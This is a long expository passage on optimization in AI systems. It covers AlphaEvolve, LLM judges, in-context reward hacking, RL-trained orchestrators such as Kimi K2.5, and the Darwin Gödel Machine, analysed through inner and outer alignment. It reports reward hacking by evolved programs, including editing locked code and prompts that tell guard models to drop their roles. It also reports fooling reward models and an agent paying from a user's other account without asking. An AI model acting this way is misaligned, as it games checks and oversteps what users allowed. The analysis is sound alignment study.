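Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another program sped up an important part of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The matrix search found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

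Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, got comparable ones in a day or two.

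A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in chip design, databases and DNA sequencing, where an improved model made 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. On an electricity grid planning problem, the share of cases where a neural network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. These are the company's own figures. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026. Researchers outside Google have built similar systems, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

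Evolution may contribute less to such results, and the language model more, than one would infer from the final scores. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) analyzed the logs of earlier runs and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. In independent sampling, the model generates many separate solutions without seeing any earlier winners, and the scaffold keeps the best one. This is still a search with the same objective, so the finding does not change whether the scaffold optimizes.

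### The evaluator's code is the objective

An experiment with a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows that AlphaEvolve's objective is in its evaluator. The problem is to place rectangular tiles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. For n = 2025, a simple method needs 4,048 tiles and the best one needs 2,112. Georgiev and colleagues told the language model to find a method for every n, but their evaluator tested programs only on perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal for all perfect squares and inconsistent for other values.

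The prompt's instructions were correct, but they affected only which programs the model proposed. The evaluator determined which programs survived, and it gave no credit for solving the other cases.

A gap in an evaluator can also let through programs that do not solve the problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to search for rules for which earlier tokens a language model should keep in its limited memory. The search found a program that did nothing, and the evaluator accepted its list of tokens to keep without checking that the list had the right length for the memory budget. In a later run, another program exploited a similar gap by changing code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks the part of a program that the model may edit, but it did not enforce the marks,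 and its default prompt did not mention them. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one instead.

This is a specification failure, and therefore an outer alignment failure. The search did what the code rewarded, but the engineers had left out a condition they cared about. No trained component made an error, and a check on the length of the list would have fixed the first omission.

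Finding all such gaps in advance is much harder than fixing one. Georgiev and colleagues ran into "leaky" evaluators when a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the code checked only separate points. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it toward valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports reward hacking (a high score obtained without doing the intended task) when researchers evolved probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. On test data, the evolved probes improved on the starting design by less than expected.

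An evolutionary search makes such errors worse, because it uses high-scoring programs as parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes the evaluator, and bars programs suspected of cheating from becoming parents. This protects against gaps in the evaluator that nobody thought of, but it makes a language model's judgment part of the objective.

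### What a hand-written search can replace

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that hard-coded optimization might reduce the risk from mesa-optimizers. A standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines a hand-written tree search with trained heuristics to play Go, chess and shogi. To play chess well without this search, a network would plausibly have to learn something like it. If programmers supply the search, training should be less likely to produce another one inside the network.

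The toy model in the same paper does not produce this result by itself. If a hand-written search adds the same number of bits to every possible design, it does not change how much learned search gives the highest total. The result also requires diminishing returns, so that a system with a strong search gains less from a second one. This seems likely in chess, but it depends on the task.

Hard-coded optimization can also make the objective easier to control, because programmers can write the objective themselves or train a component to predict it. Training a component to predict the reward corrects false predictions even when they happen to lead to good behavior, whereas a network trained only on its behavior can score perfectly with the wrong objective.

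However, Hubinger and colleagues point out that training data doesn't fully determine how a learned model of the objective behaves on other inputs. In the maze example, where every door was red, a component could predict the reward perfectly by recognizing either doors or red things. Connecting it to a hand-written search would not determine which it had learned, and the search might then efficiently seek out red objects instead of doors.

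The argument about learned search applies only weakly to AlphaEvolve. Google had already trained the Gemini models for general use, and putting a loop around them does not remove any search that training may have produced. At most, a good loop lets developers use a weaker model. Georgiev and colleagues compared two models, one of which cost about 15 times as much as the other for input and 30 times as much for output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls on an easy problem but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

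The trend in these systems is also toward stronger models. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small models and millions of samples, and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and benefits from the strongest models available. Its scaffold still contains a hand-written search, but the model contributes more to finding each candidate than it did in FunSearch.

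The argument about the objective fits AlphaEvolve much better. When the evaluator is ordinary code, people specify the objective directly, so it does not depend on how a trained network generalizes. They can still specify it badly, as the tiling and memory experiments show.

### Language models as judges

The clarity of a report or the safety of a reply is harder to measure in code than a count of tiles, so developers often have a trained model score the candidates. The search is still hand-written, but its objective is partly in the model's weights, and this is the kind of learned objective that Hubinger and colleagues warned about. Like a model router, a search tends to pick candidates whose estimated scores are too high, and the effect can be severe when there are many candidates.

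Suppose one answer in 200 contains something that makes a judge wrongly give it a perfect score, and that honest answers almost never get one. If a program generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them wrongly gets a perfect score, and the program will then probably keep such an answer.

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues had this problem when they built an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot respond unsafely, to help developers find its weaknesses. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that they used a reward model, a network trained to score responses, to estimate how unsafe each response was. The search found prompts that worked on the chatbot, but it also found prompts that made the reward model classify safe responses as unsafe. The search prioritized these too because they got high scores. The researchers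 switched to a judge that compares responses instead of scoring them separately, which was harder to fool.

Here the developers specified the right quality, but the reward model did not measure it accurately. Hubinger and colleagues treat a trained objective inside a hand-written search as a mesa-objective, so on their account the mismatch between the reward model's scores and what is actually unsafe is an inner alignment failure. It would have been an outer alignment failure if the developers had asked for the wrong quality, such as rude responses instead of unsafe ones. Because the fault was in the reward model, rewriting the instructions would not have corrected it.

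*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a similar failure in a production system that revised its own prompt. A language model judged whether the system gave good reasons for its findings. One revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

A judge's errors matter only when they favor some answers over others, and the damage then depends on how hard the search selects. For a program that draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the highest-scoring one, Wahi cites a limit on how far its output can drift from the model's ordinary output:

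$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{selected} \,\|\, \text{ordinary}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The limit grows slowly, from 1.40 for n = 10 to 5.91 for n = 1,000. The limit does not carry over directly to AlphaEvolve, where each round changes the prompts that produce the next candidates. A small divergence also does not guarantee safety, because a judge may make serious errors about ordinary answers.

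*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how true quality changes as a program selects more strongly for a judge's score. Under the paper's assumptions, quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once, at a "hacking threshold" beyond which a higher score means a worse result. A developer could stop at that threshold, but finding it requires a measure of quality that does not come from the judge.

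A language model can distort the objective even when it doesn't assign the scores. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a logic puzzle with three guards in front of three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only about the prize behind a particular door. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door, and its score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors. Cheap language models played the guards.

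Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won the top prize of $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guard models misinterpreted its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then generated questions that told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and one of these won $110 every time.

The evaluator counted the money correctly, and the puzzle's rules were in the guards' prompts. The weak point was the trained models' ability to follow those rules. The selection was in readable code, but the idea for the exploit came from the trained language model that proposed the changes, not from chance mutation. That model wrote that it would attack the simulation instead of playing within the puzzle's rules.

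### Optimization that nobody wrote

A feedback loop can push a measure upward even if no programmer wrote a search for that purpose. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, studies this in models with fixed weights that act, see the effects in their next prompt and act again. Let R be the measure the model is supposed to improve, S a harmful side effect, and w₀ and wₙ the situation at the beginning and end. In-context reward hacking occurs when

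$$R(w_n) > R(w_0) \quad \text{and} \quad S(w_n) > S(w_0).$$

Pan and colleagues first published these experiments in 2024. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude 3, so the results do not measure how current models behave.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news stories in the style of four news organizations. In each round, it tried to write a more engaging post than the last. GPT-3.5 stood in for the public and chose between the two posts, and the winner went into the next prompt. Over 11 rounds, the posts became more engaging, as judged by GPT-3.5, and more toxic, according to a widely used classifier. Toxicity stayed low, however, averaging roughly 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, the effect was stronger in the larger models.

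Another experiment used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent operates software for a user. The researchers added up to three errors to each task and had GPT-4 rate the severity of any unsafe actions from 0 to 3. In one case, an agent had to pay someone $332, but the account did not have enough money. When its attempt to add funds failed, the agent looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one without asking. Unsafe actions tended to become more severe after each error, with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and with two prompts.

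The evidence that these agents also got better at their tasks is weaker than it looks. The researchers plotted a running total of helpfulness, adding the tasks with one error to those with none, then the tasks with two, and so on. This total cannot fall, so a rising curve doesn't show that the agents improved. The plot does show that they completed some tasks despite the errors, which is enough to explain how they came to take more risks.

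The two experiments also differ in how much of the optimization was written in code. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers' code kept the winner of each comparison, much as AlphaEvolve's database keeps good programs, although the code was meant to imitate how engagement figures would influence an agent. In the payment example, no code compared alternatives. The agent followed a single path and changed course when something failed, which is closer to control in Demski's sense than to selection. As with any prompted orchestrator, it is an open question whether the model compared several courses of action internally.

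With the original prompt, the rise in toxicity was a failure of specification, and so of outer alignment, because the prompt asked for engagement and did not mention civility. But when the researchers asked for a more engaging post "that is not toxic", toxicity still rose, though by less. The trained model did not reliably satisfy the added condition. This is a failure of a learned part, but it does not show that the model had a hidden objective. GPT-4 may just have been bad at following two competing instructions.

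Later work suggests that the problem also occurs outside these experiments. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which one model repeatedly revised its work in response to another model's scores. The scores could keep rising while the work's true quality fell, again without any change to the weights. Pan also says that feedback loops later led to misalignment in xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

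How long the damage lasts depends on what the loop changes. Wahi notes that a misleading explanation in one conversation may affect a single answer, while a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. Developers can read such a prompt and restore an earlier version, but they may not be able to predict the model's behavior from the prompt's wording. Pan therefore recommends testing models over more rounds of feedback and with unexpected errors, since the loop can't run in a test that asks for only one response.

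## Orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning

A developer can train an orchestrator on the results of its delegation instead of relying on a prompt and general training. Gradient descent then selects the orchestrator by how well the whole system performs, which is close to the situation for which Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment.

Companies seldom reveal whether they train their orchestrators by reinforcement learning. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described how the agents in Codex and Claude Code work in parallel, but have not said whether they used reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate. The clearest public example of such training in Zhang's survey is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early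 2026.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

The orchestrator in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) has tools for search, browsing and code, and two more for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and system prompt that the orchestrator writes, so the subagents' roles are not defined in advance. The other gives a subagent a task, and the subagent returns a single message when it is done. Moonshot's launch post gives the limits as 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls.

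Moonshot calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. It repeats four steps:

1. The orchestrator attempts the same task several times. In each attempt it can create subagents or do the work itself.
2. The subagents carry out their tasks. They are frozen copies of the model from an earlier point in training, so their weights do not change, and the orchestrator receives their reports in the same way as it receives a web page.
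3. A reward function scores each attempt.
4. The training program compares each score with the average for that task. It makes the tokens that the orchestrator wrote in above-average attempts more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the update reinforces everything the orchestrator wrote in the two successful attempts, including any instructions for a pointless subagent.

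Moonshot froze the subagents because a wrong answer does not show which model caused the error. The orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or a subagent may have misread a page. Training both would often change the one that had worked correctly. To save computation, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small subagents first and larger ones later.

The training tasks also encourage delegation, although the prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel. Many tasks involve searching a large number of independent sources or downloading many files, which a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit.

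The reward for a solution y to a task x is

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x, y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x, y).$$

The last term measures the success and quality of the solution. The orchestrator earns r_parallel for creating subagents and r_finish for subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually lowers λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the last term counts.

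### Serial collapse and spurious parallelism

Moonshot added the temporary rewards to prevent two failures. In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. In *spurious parallelism*, it creates many subagents without dividing the task usefully, because it earns a reward for creating them. Some invented values show how the rewards affect each behavior:

| Behavior | Task success | Parallel reward | Finish reward | Total if λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.3 | Total if both are 0 |
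|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divides the task clumsily | 0.45 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Divides the task well | 0.60 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.17 | 0.60 |
| Creates subagents that accomplish nothing | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Works alone and gives subagents trivial tasks | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

An orchestrator that has just begun to delegate divides tasks poorly and succeeds less often than it would alone. If task success were the only reward, training would favor working alone, and the orchestrator might never practice enough to divide tasks well. The parallel reward makes delegating score higher than working alone, but it also rewards creating subagents that accomplish nothing. With the finish reward added, dividing a task poorly scores 0.31 higher than creating these useless subagents, up from 0.10.

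However, an orchestrator could exploit the finish reward by doing the whole task itself and asking ten subagents to reply with the word "done". All ten would finish, and in the example this would earn more than a genuine but clumsy division of the task. Moonshot does not specify what counts as a finished subtask, so it may have prevented this. Lowering both temporary rewards to zero is a more dependable remedy, because trivial subtasks then earn nothing extra.

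Moonshot wanted useful parallel work and rewarded the number of subagents, a proxy that often accompanies it. An orchestrator that creates useless subagents is doing what it is rewarded for, so spurious parallelism is a failure of outer alignment while the bonus is in place.

Moonshot also changed how it counts the length of an attempt. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage t the orchestrator takes some steps of its own and may start a group of subagents. The *critical steps* are

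$$\sum_{t} \big( m_t + \max_i s_{t,i} \big),$$

where m_t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes itself and s_{t,i} is the number that subagent i takes. The maximum picks out the subagent that takes the most steps. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to write the answer. That makes 54 steps in total but only 32 critical steps. If the orchestrator splits the longest subtask evenly between two subagents, the total is still 54, but the critical steps fall to 17.

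Because Moonshot limits critical steps during training, an orchestrator can complete a large task within the limit only by dividing it fairly evenly. But another subagent that spent 15 steps on something useless would not be penalized, because it would raise the total to 69 steps and leave the critical steps at 17. A habit of creating too many subagents could therefore outlast the reward that produced it. Moonshot also rewards its models for using fewer tokens, which might discourage this habit, but it does not specify whether the subagents' tokens count.

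### Results against a fair baseline

Moonshot tested the swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch (a test of collecting many items from the web) and an in-house benchmark. The WideSearch score, item F1, accounts for both missing and incorrect items.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
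| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

These figures come from Moonshot, the developer. On BrowseComp, the swarm beats a plain single agent by 17.8 points, mostly because the plain agent automatically fails any question on which it exceeds its context window of 256,000 tokens. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history at a certain length and continue, it scored 74.9, which reduces the swarm's lead to 3.5 points, from a single run. The larger gain on Moonshot's own benchmark is less informative, because the company designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

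The swarm may also have done much more work than the single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100. Moonshot did not compare the swarm with a single agent that used the same total number of tokens, a comparison Tran and Kiela made for prompted systems. It also did not test the same swarm with an orchestrator that lacked this training, so the scores do not show how much the training contributed. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together, which suggests that the orchestrator was learning something useful.

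The claimed speed-up comes from WideSearch, where the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, with the advantage growing as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. In the Kimi launch post, Moonshot describes this as needing fewer critical steps, which shortens running time by a similar proportion. Steps can differ greatly in length, so the actual time saved may vary. Moonshot also claims in the post that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal evaluations, which would make it five times as fast.

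According to Zhang, Moonshot's next version, K2.6, allows up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, and includes a preview of coordination between agents from different vendors. Zhang treats these numbers as the company's claims because nobody outside Moonshot has reproduced them. The later model Kimi K3 was fairly selective in the delegation test by Ding and colleagues, so if Moonshot trained it in a similar way, the training has not made it delegate indiscriminately.

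### A token router and an orchestrator in one model

Kimi K2.5 is itself an MoE model. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token, and its token routers select 8 of 384 experts. The orchestrator is this entire model, running with a prompt and tools. When it writes a 100-token instruction for a subagent, the token router in each MoE layer selects experts 100 times.

| | Token router | Orchestrator |
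|---|---|---|
| When it chooses | For every token, in every MoE layer | At each step of a task, up to 15 or 100 times in Moonshot's tests |
| Options | About 11 quadrillion sets of 8 experts | Any instructions it can write, for any number of subagents up to the limit |
| Information it uses | The hidden vector of one token | The request, its own earlier steps and the subagents' reports |
| Usual training signal | The gradient through the experts that ran | The reward for a whole attempt, compared with other attempts |
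| What it can represent | How well a hidden vector matches each expert's row | Plans, predictions and possibly goals, in text or in activations |

The orchestrator's instructions can describe a result to achieve, which the token router can't do by choosing a set of experts. This difference matters more than the number of options, which is a poor guide to which controller is more powerful. The router only keeps the highest eight of 384 scores. The orchestrator has even more options, since a vocabulary of only 32,000 tokens would allow about 10⁴⁵ ten-token instructions, but nearly all of them would be nonsense, and the model considers very few of the rest.

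A token router's training signal usually gives a precise correction for each token but no information about how the experts that did not run would have performed. An orchestrator's training runs alternatives, so if one attempt divides a list of companies by industry and another divides it alphabetically, the program can compare the results. But it can compare only the divisions the orchestrator tries, which is why serial collapse is hard to escape once it occurs.

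However, it is hard to tell from a single reward for an attempt which decision helped. Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to create a subagent, whom to give a task to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. In a collection of 84 works, Zhang found no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. If an orchestrator stops after 60 of 70 companies, its only feedback on that mistake is the score for the finished list, and only if the grader notices the gap.

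The orchestrator is a whole network that can reason in writing, read the results of its earlier choices and change its plan, so the argument that the token router cannot search does not apply to it.

### Two smaller trained orchestrators

Two research groups trained orchestrators from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. In *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the orchestrator can answer a question itself or call any of 12 other models. In *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026), it learns to write a plan and assign each part to one of nine commercial models, along with a method such as web search or running code. Both groups left the other models' weights unchanged, as Moonshot did with its subagents.

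| | Kimi K2.5 | xRouter | Uno-Orchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Task success, plus temporary rewards for parallel work and finished subtasks | A bonus for a correct answer, reduced by its cost | Correctness, reduced slightly by cost, with a little credit for well-formed plans that fail |
| Preparation | General training in reasoning and tool use | None for routing | 61,201 examples of planning and routing |
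| What the orchestrator learned | To do more work in parallel | To answer directly or pick a model | To plan and route more accurately, though how often it divides tasks is unknown |

The reward for xRouter is

$$R = R_{\text{binary}} \times (K - \lambda C),$$

where R_binary is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, K is a fixed bonus, C is the cost and λ is the strength of the penalty. A wrong answer earns nothing, however cheap it was. This differs from a rule that subtracts the cost of every answer. Suppose K is 1, λ is 0.05 for each cent, and a very hard question gives a small model a 1% chance of success for 0.1 cents and a large one a 5% chance for 5 cents. The average reward is about 0.010 for the small model and 0.038 for the large one, so training favors the large model. If the cost counted even when the answer was wrong, the figures would be 0.005 and −0.20, and the small model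 would win. Training with xRouter's reward therefore encourages spending on nearly hopeless questions.

Training improved the router. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the version with a medium penalty answered 83% correctly at 0.32 cents per question, compared with 57% at 0.49 cents before training. GPT-5 scored 84% in the same role but cost almost nine times as much. The trained router's advantage over the untrained GPT-5-nano was less clear. GPT-5-nano was cheaper on all eight benchmarks compared, and its accuracy was within 6 points of the trained router's on each. The trained router was more accurate on five of them but cost 1.5 to 2.2 times as much.

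Qian and colleagues had hoped the router would learn to change models after seeing an intermediate result, consult several models in parallel or have one model refine another's answer. Instead it learned to read the query, pick a model and format the reply. They blame limited exploration, because training rarely finds a better pattern once a simple one works reasonably well. This resembles serial collapse, but a simpler explanation is that, to control costs, they had disabled simultaneous calls to several models and chains of calls. If these settings applied during training, the router could not have learned much of what they hoped for.

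The starting model also mattered. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed to learn routing. The newer Qwen3-4B still tried to solve problems through its own reasoning after training that should have taught it to call other models.

Cui and colleagues avoided this difficulty by starting with examples from stronger models. Half of the examples sent out several subtasks at once, 30% worked through subtasks one at a time, 16% answered directly and 4% repaired a plan that had failed. Reinforcement learning then used 2,976 questions that the stronger models had failed to answer correctly. The reward simplifies to

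$$R = b\,(1 - \alpha \hat c) + (1 - b)\,S,$$

where b is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, ĉ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and S is the credit for a well-formed plan. With α at 0.1 and S at most 0.1, a correct answer earns at least 0.9 and a wrong one at most 0.1. The orchestrator cannot profit from answers that are cheap but wrong.

Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose from 48.1% to 61.3% after the examples and to 77.0% after reinforcement learning, while the cost per query fell from about 18 cents to 10 cents. Claude Opus alone averaged 74.3%, calculated slightly differently, at $5.58 per query, so the orchestrator's main benefit is its lower price. Cui and colleagues say they kept training and test data separate, but their published list of data sources combines the two.

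It is less clear what the orchestrator learned about delegation. The researchers report how often each pattern occurred in the examples, but not how often the trained orchestrator used it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from picking better models rather than dividing tasks better.

Cui and colleagues concluded from one experiment that their orchestrator had used models' brand names as a shortcut when it could see them. During reinforcement learning, they hid the names behind labels such as "Worker 1" and reassigned the labels for each attempt. When they removed this masking in an earlier version of the system, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, but the cost per query rose from 16 to 82 cents. A well-known name is a reasonable sign of ability, but it does not show whether a cheaper model would do as well.

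### Looking for a mesa-objective

If any of these orchestrators searches through plans using an objective in its weights, it is a mesa-optimizer, because gradient descent selected those weights by the results of its choices. But this selection does not show that an orchestrator searches, because it can earn a high reward without comparing plans, by following a rule such as "give each item on a list to a separate subagent". The training program compares attempts, and the orchestrator may only carry out what worked.

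A demonstration in the *Kimi K2.5* report shows how easily an orchestrator that is following a rule can be mistaken for one that is planning. Moonshot gave the model 24 hours of video game footage in 32 files, and the orchestrator created a subagent for each file. This division suits the task well, but the orchestrator's written reasoning refers to an instruction file that recommended parallel subagents for any video of 25 megabytes or more.

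The failures the developers observed can also be explained without a hidden objective. Spurious parallelism earned reward while the bonus lasted, the preference for brand names can be a learned association, and a router that only picks a model may have had no opportunity to learn anything else. Still, Hubinger and colleagues' toy model gives some reason to expect an orchestrator to use search, because its tasks are varied.

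xRouter is a good place to look for an objective, because its reward specifies how much money a correct answer is worth. Suppose a medium model costs 1 cent and succeeds 85% of the time, while a large one succeeds 92% of the time. With K at 1 and λ at 0.05, the large model gives the higher average reward as long as it costs less than about 2.4 cents. An investigator could change only the large model's price in the prompt and record when the router stops choosing it. If the router switched near the right price on many kinds of questions, this would suggest that it weighs cost against success as the reward does. If it consistently switched at prices that implied a different value for a correct answer, this would be evidence of a mesa-objective that differs from the base objective. Erratic switching would suggest that it has no stable objective of this kind.

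Qian and colleagues varied the prices during training but do not report such a test. Their results give a reason to doubt that the router has the right trade-off. With a hand-written rule that subtracts λ times the cost, raising λ never leads to a more expensive choice if the estimates stay the same. Yet the router trained with the strongest penalty cost more to run than the one trained with the medium penalty on six of eight benchmarks. They suggest that a very strong penalty made training less predictable, but random differences between training runs could also explain the result.

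An inner alignment failure could also have arisen in Kimi K2.5, because the reward for creating subagents disappeared during training. If the orchestrator acquired the objective of creating many subagents while the reward lasted, it might have kept that objective afterwards. That objective would differ from the final base objective, which does not reward creating subagents for its own sake.

To test whether an orchestrator pursues parallel work as a goal or only delegates out of habit, an investigator could give it a task for which subagents are useless and tell it to save tokens because the user pays for each one. It might still create subagents out of habit, so the investigator would also have to remove the tool that creates them, so that it can't delegate out of habit, and leave one that runs code. An orchestrator that pursued parallel work as a goal might then write a program to start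 several workers at once, despite the instruction to save tokens. If it found such workarounds in many different settings, it would resemble the maze agent that navigates skillfully to the wrong object.

Evidence from inside the model would be stronger. Researchers would look for a representation of how well each plan is likely to do, then alter it and see whether the orchestrator switches plans. Outsiders could try this on Kimi K2.5 because its weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen ran experiments of this kind, but these concerned single words in much smaller models. Moonshot, Qian and colleagues, and Cui and colleagues report no test for a mesa-objective, internal or behavioral.

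## Scaffolds found by automated search

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and let a program search for a better scaffold. The program tries changes to the prompts, tools and workflow around the model and keeps those that work, so what the system learns is stored as code and text. *SIA* (2026) treats changing the scaffold and changing the weights as separate ways to improve an agent. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that rules for self-improving AI are incomplete if they check only whether someone has retrained the model, because rewriting an agent's scaffold may let it reach improvements it could not reach before. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but does not run it.

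AlphaEvolve also searches for programs, but it looks for the solution to one problem at a time. A scaffold found by search is later used on tasks that were not part of the search, so a criterion that worked during the search can fail on them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. In practice, such proofs are impossible for most changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore test each change on a benchmark instead. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

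1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it does well enough, more. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

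The selection rule gives each agent a weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where α is the agent's score and n is the number of working agents it has already produced. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047. The weaker agent is therefore about half as likely to become a parent, which gives unpromising designs a chance to lead somewhere.

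The agents cannot edit the selection rule, the archive or the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also tested versions of the system without some of its parts:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
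| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the Darwin Gödel Machine used on those tasks.

The archive made the largest difference. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports a similar weakness in other systems that refine a single version, which often get stuck when an early design choice limits later edits. The comparison between runs is not entirely fair, though, because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without the archive, or with the starting agent making all the edits, cost about $10,000.

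The scores of the best agents are also somewhat inflated, because the search picked those agents by their results on the same tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark, it solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. That gain of 16.5 points is still large, but it is smaller than the 24 points measured on the tasks used in the search.

Some of the improvements also work with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench search solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent from the Polyglot search, which had used o3-mini for its exercises, transferred less well. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by little more than one point.

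### What the search added

Many of the changes added or improved tools. The SWE-bench agent could now view part of a file, replace a single passage and summarize a conversation that had grown too long. Other changes affected how it chose its answer. One made it retry when its patch (a set of code changes) altered no source files. A later one made it write up to three acceptable patches, run regression tests on each to check that existing features still worked, and have a language model pick the best. After a further change, the agent kept the patch with the highest test score and used the language model only to break ties.

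The search on Polyglot added a similar procedure. The agent makes up to three attempts, running the available tests after each and reviewing the results before trying again. If the test command succeeds, the code counts how often "PASS" and "ok" appear in the output and prefers the attempt with the higher count. This measure is rough because a "not ok" line also contains "ok", so it counts as both a pass and a failure. The flaw probably matters little, because the agent stops as soon as an attempt succeeds with no sign of failure.

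### Agentic Harness Engineering

Interest in such searches has grown since 2026, according to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026). Researchers now often call the scaffold a harness. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps its changes easy to trace. It divides the harness into seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, subagent settings and long-term memory. The starting harness has only one tool, which runs commands.

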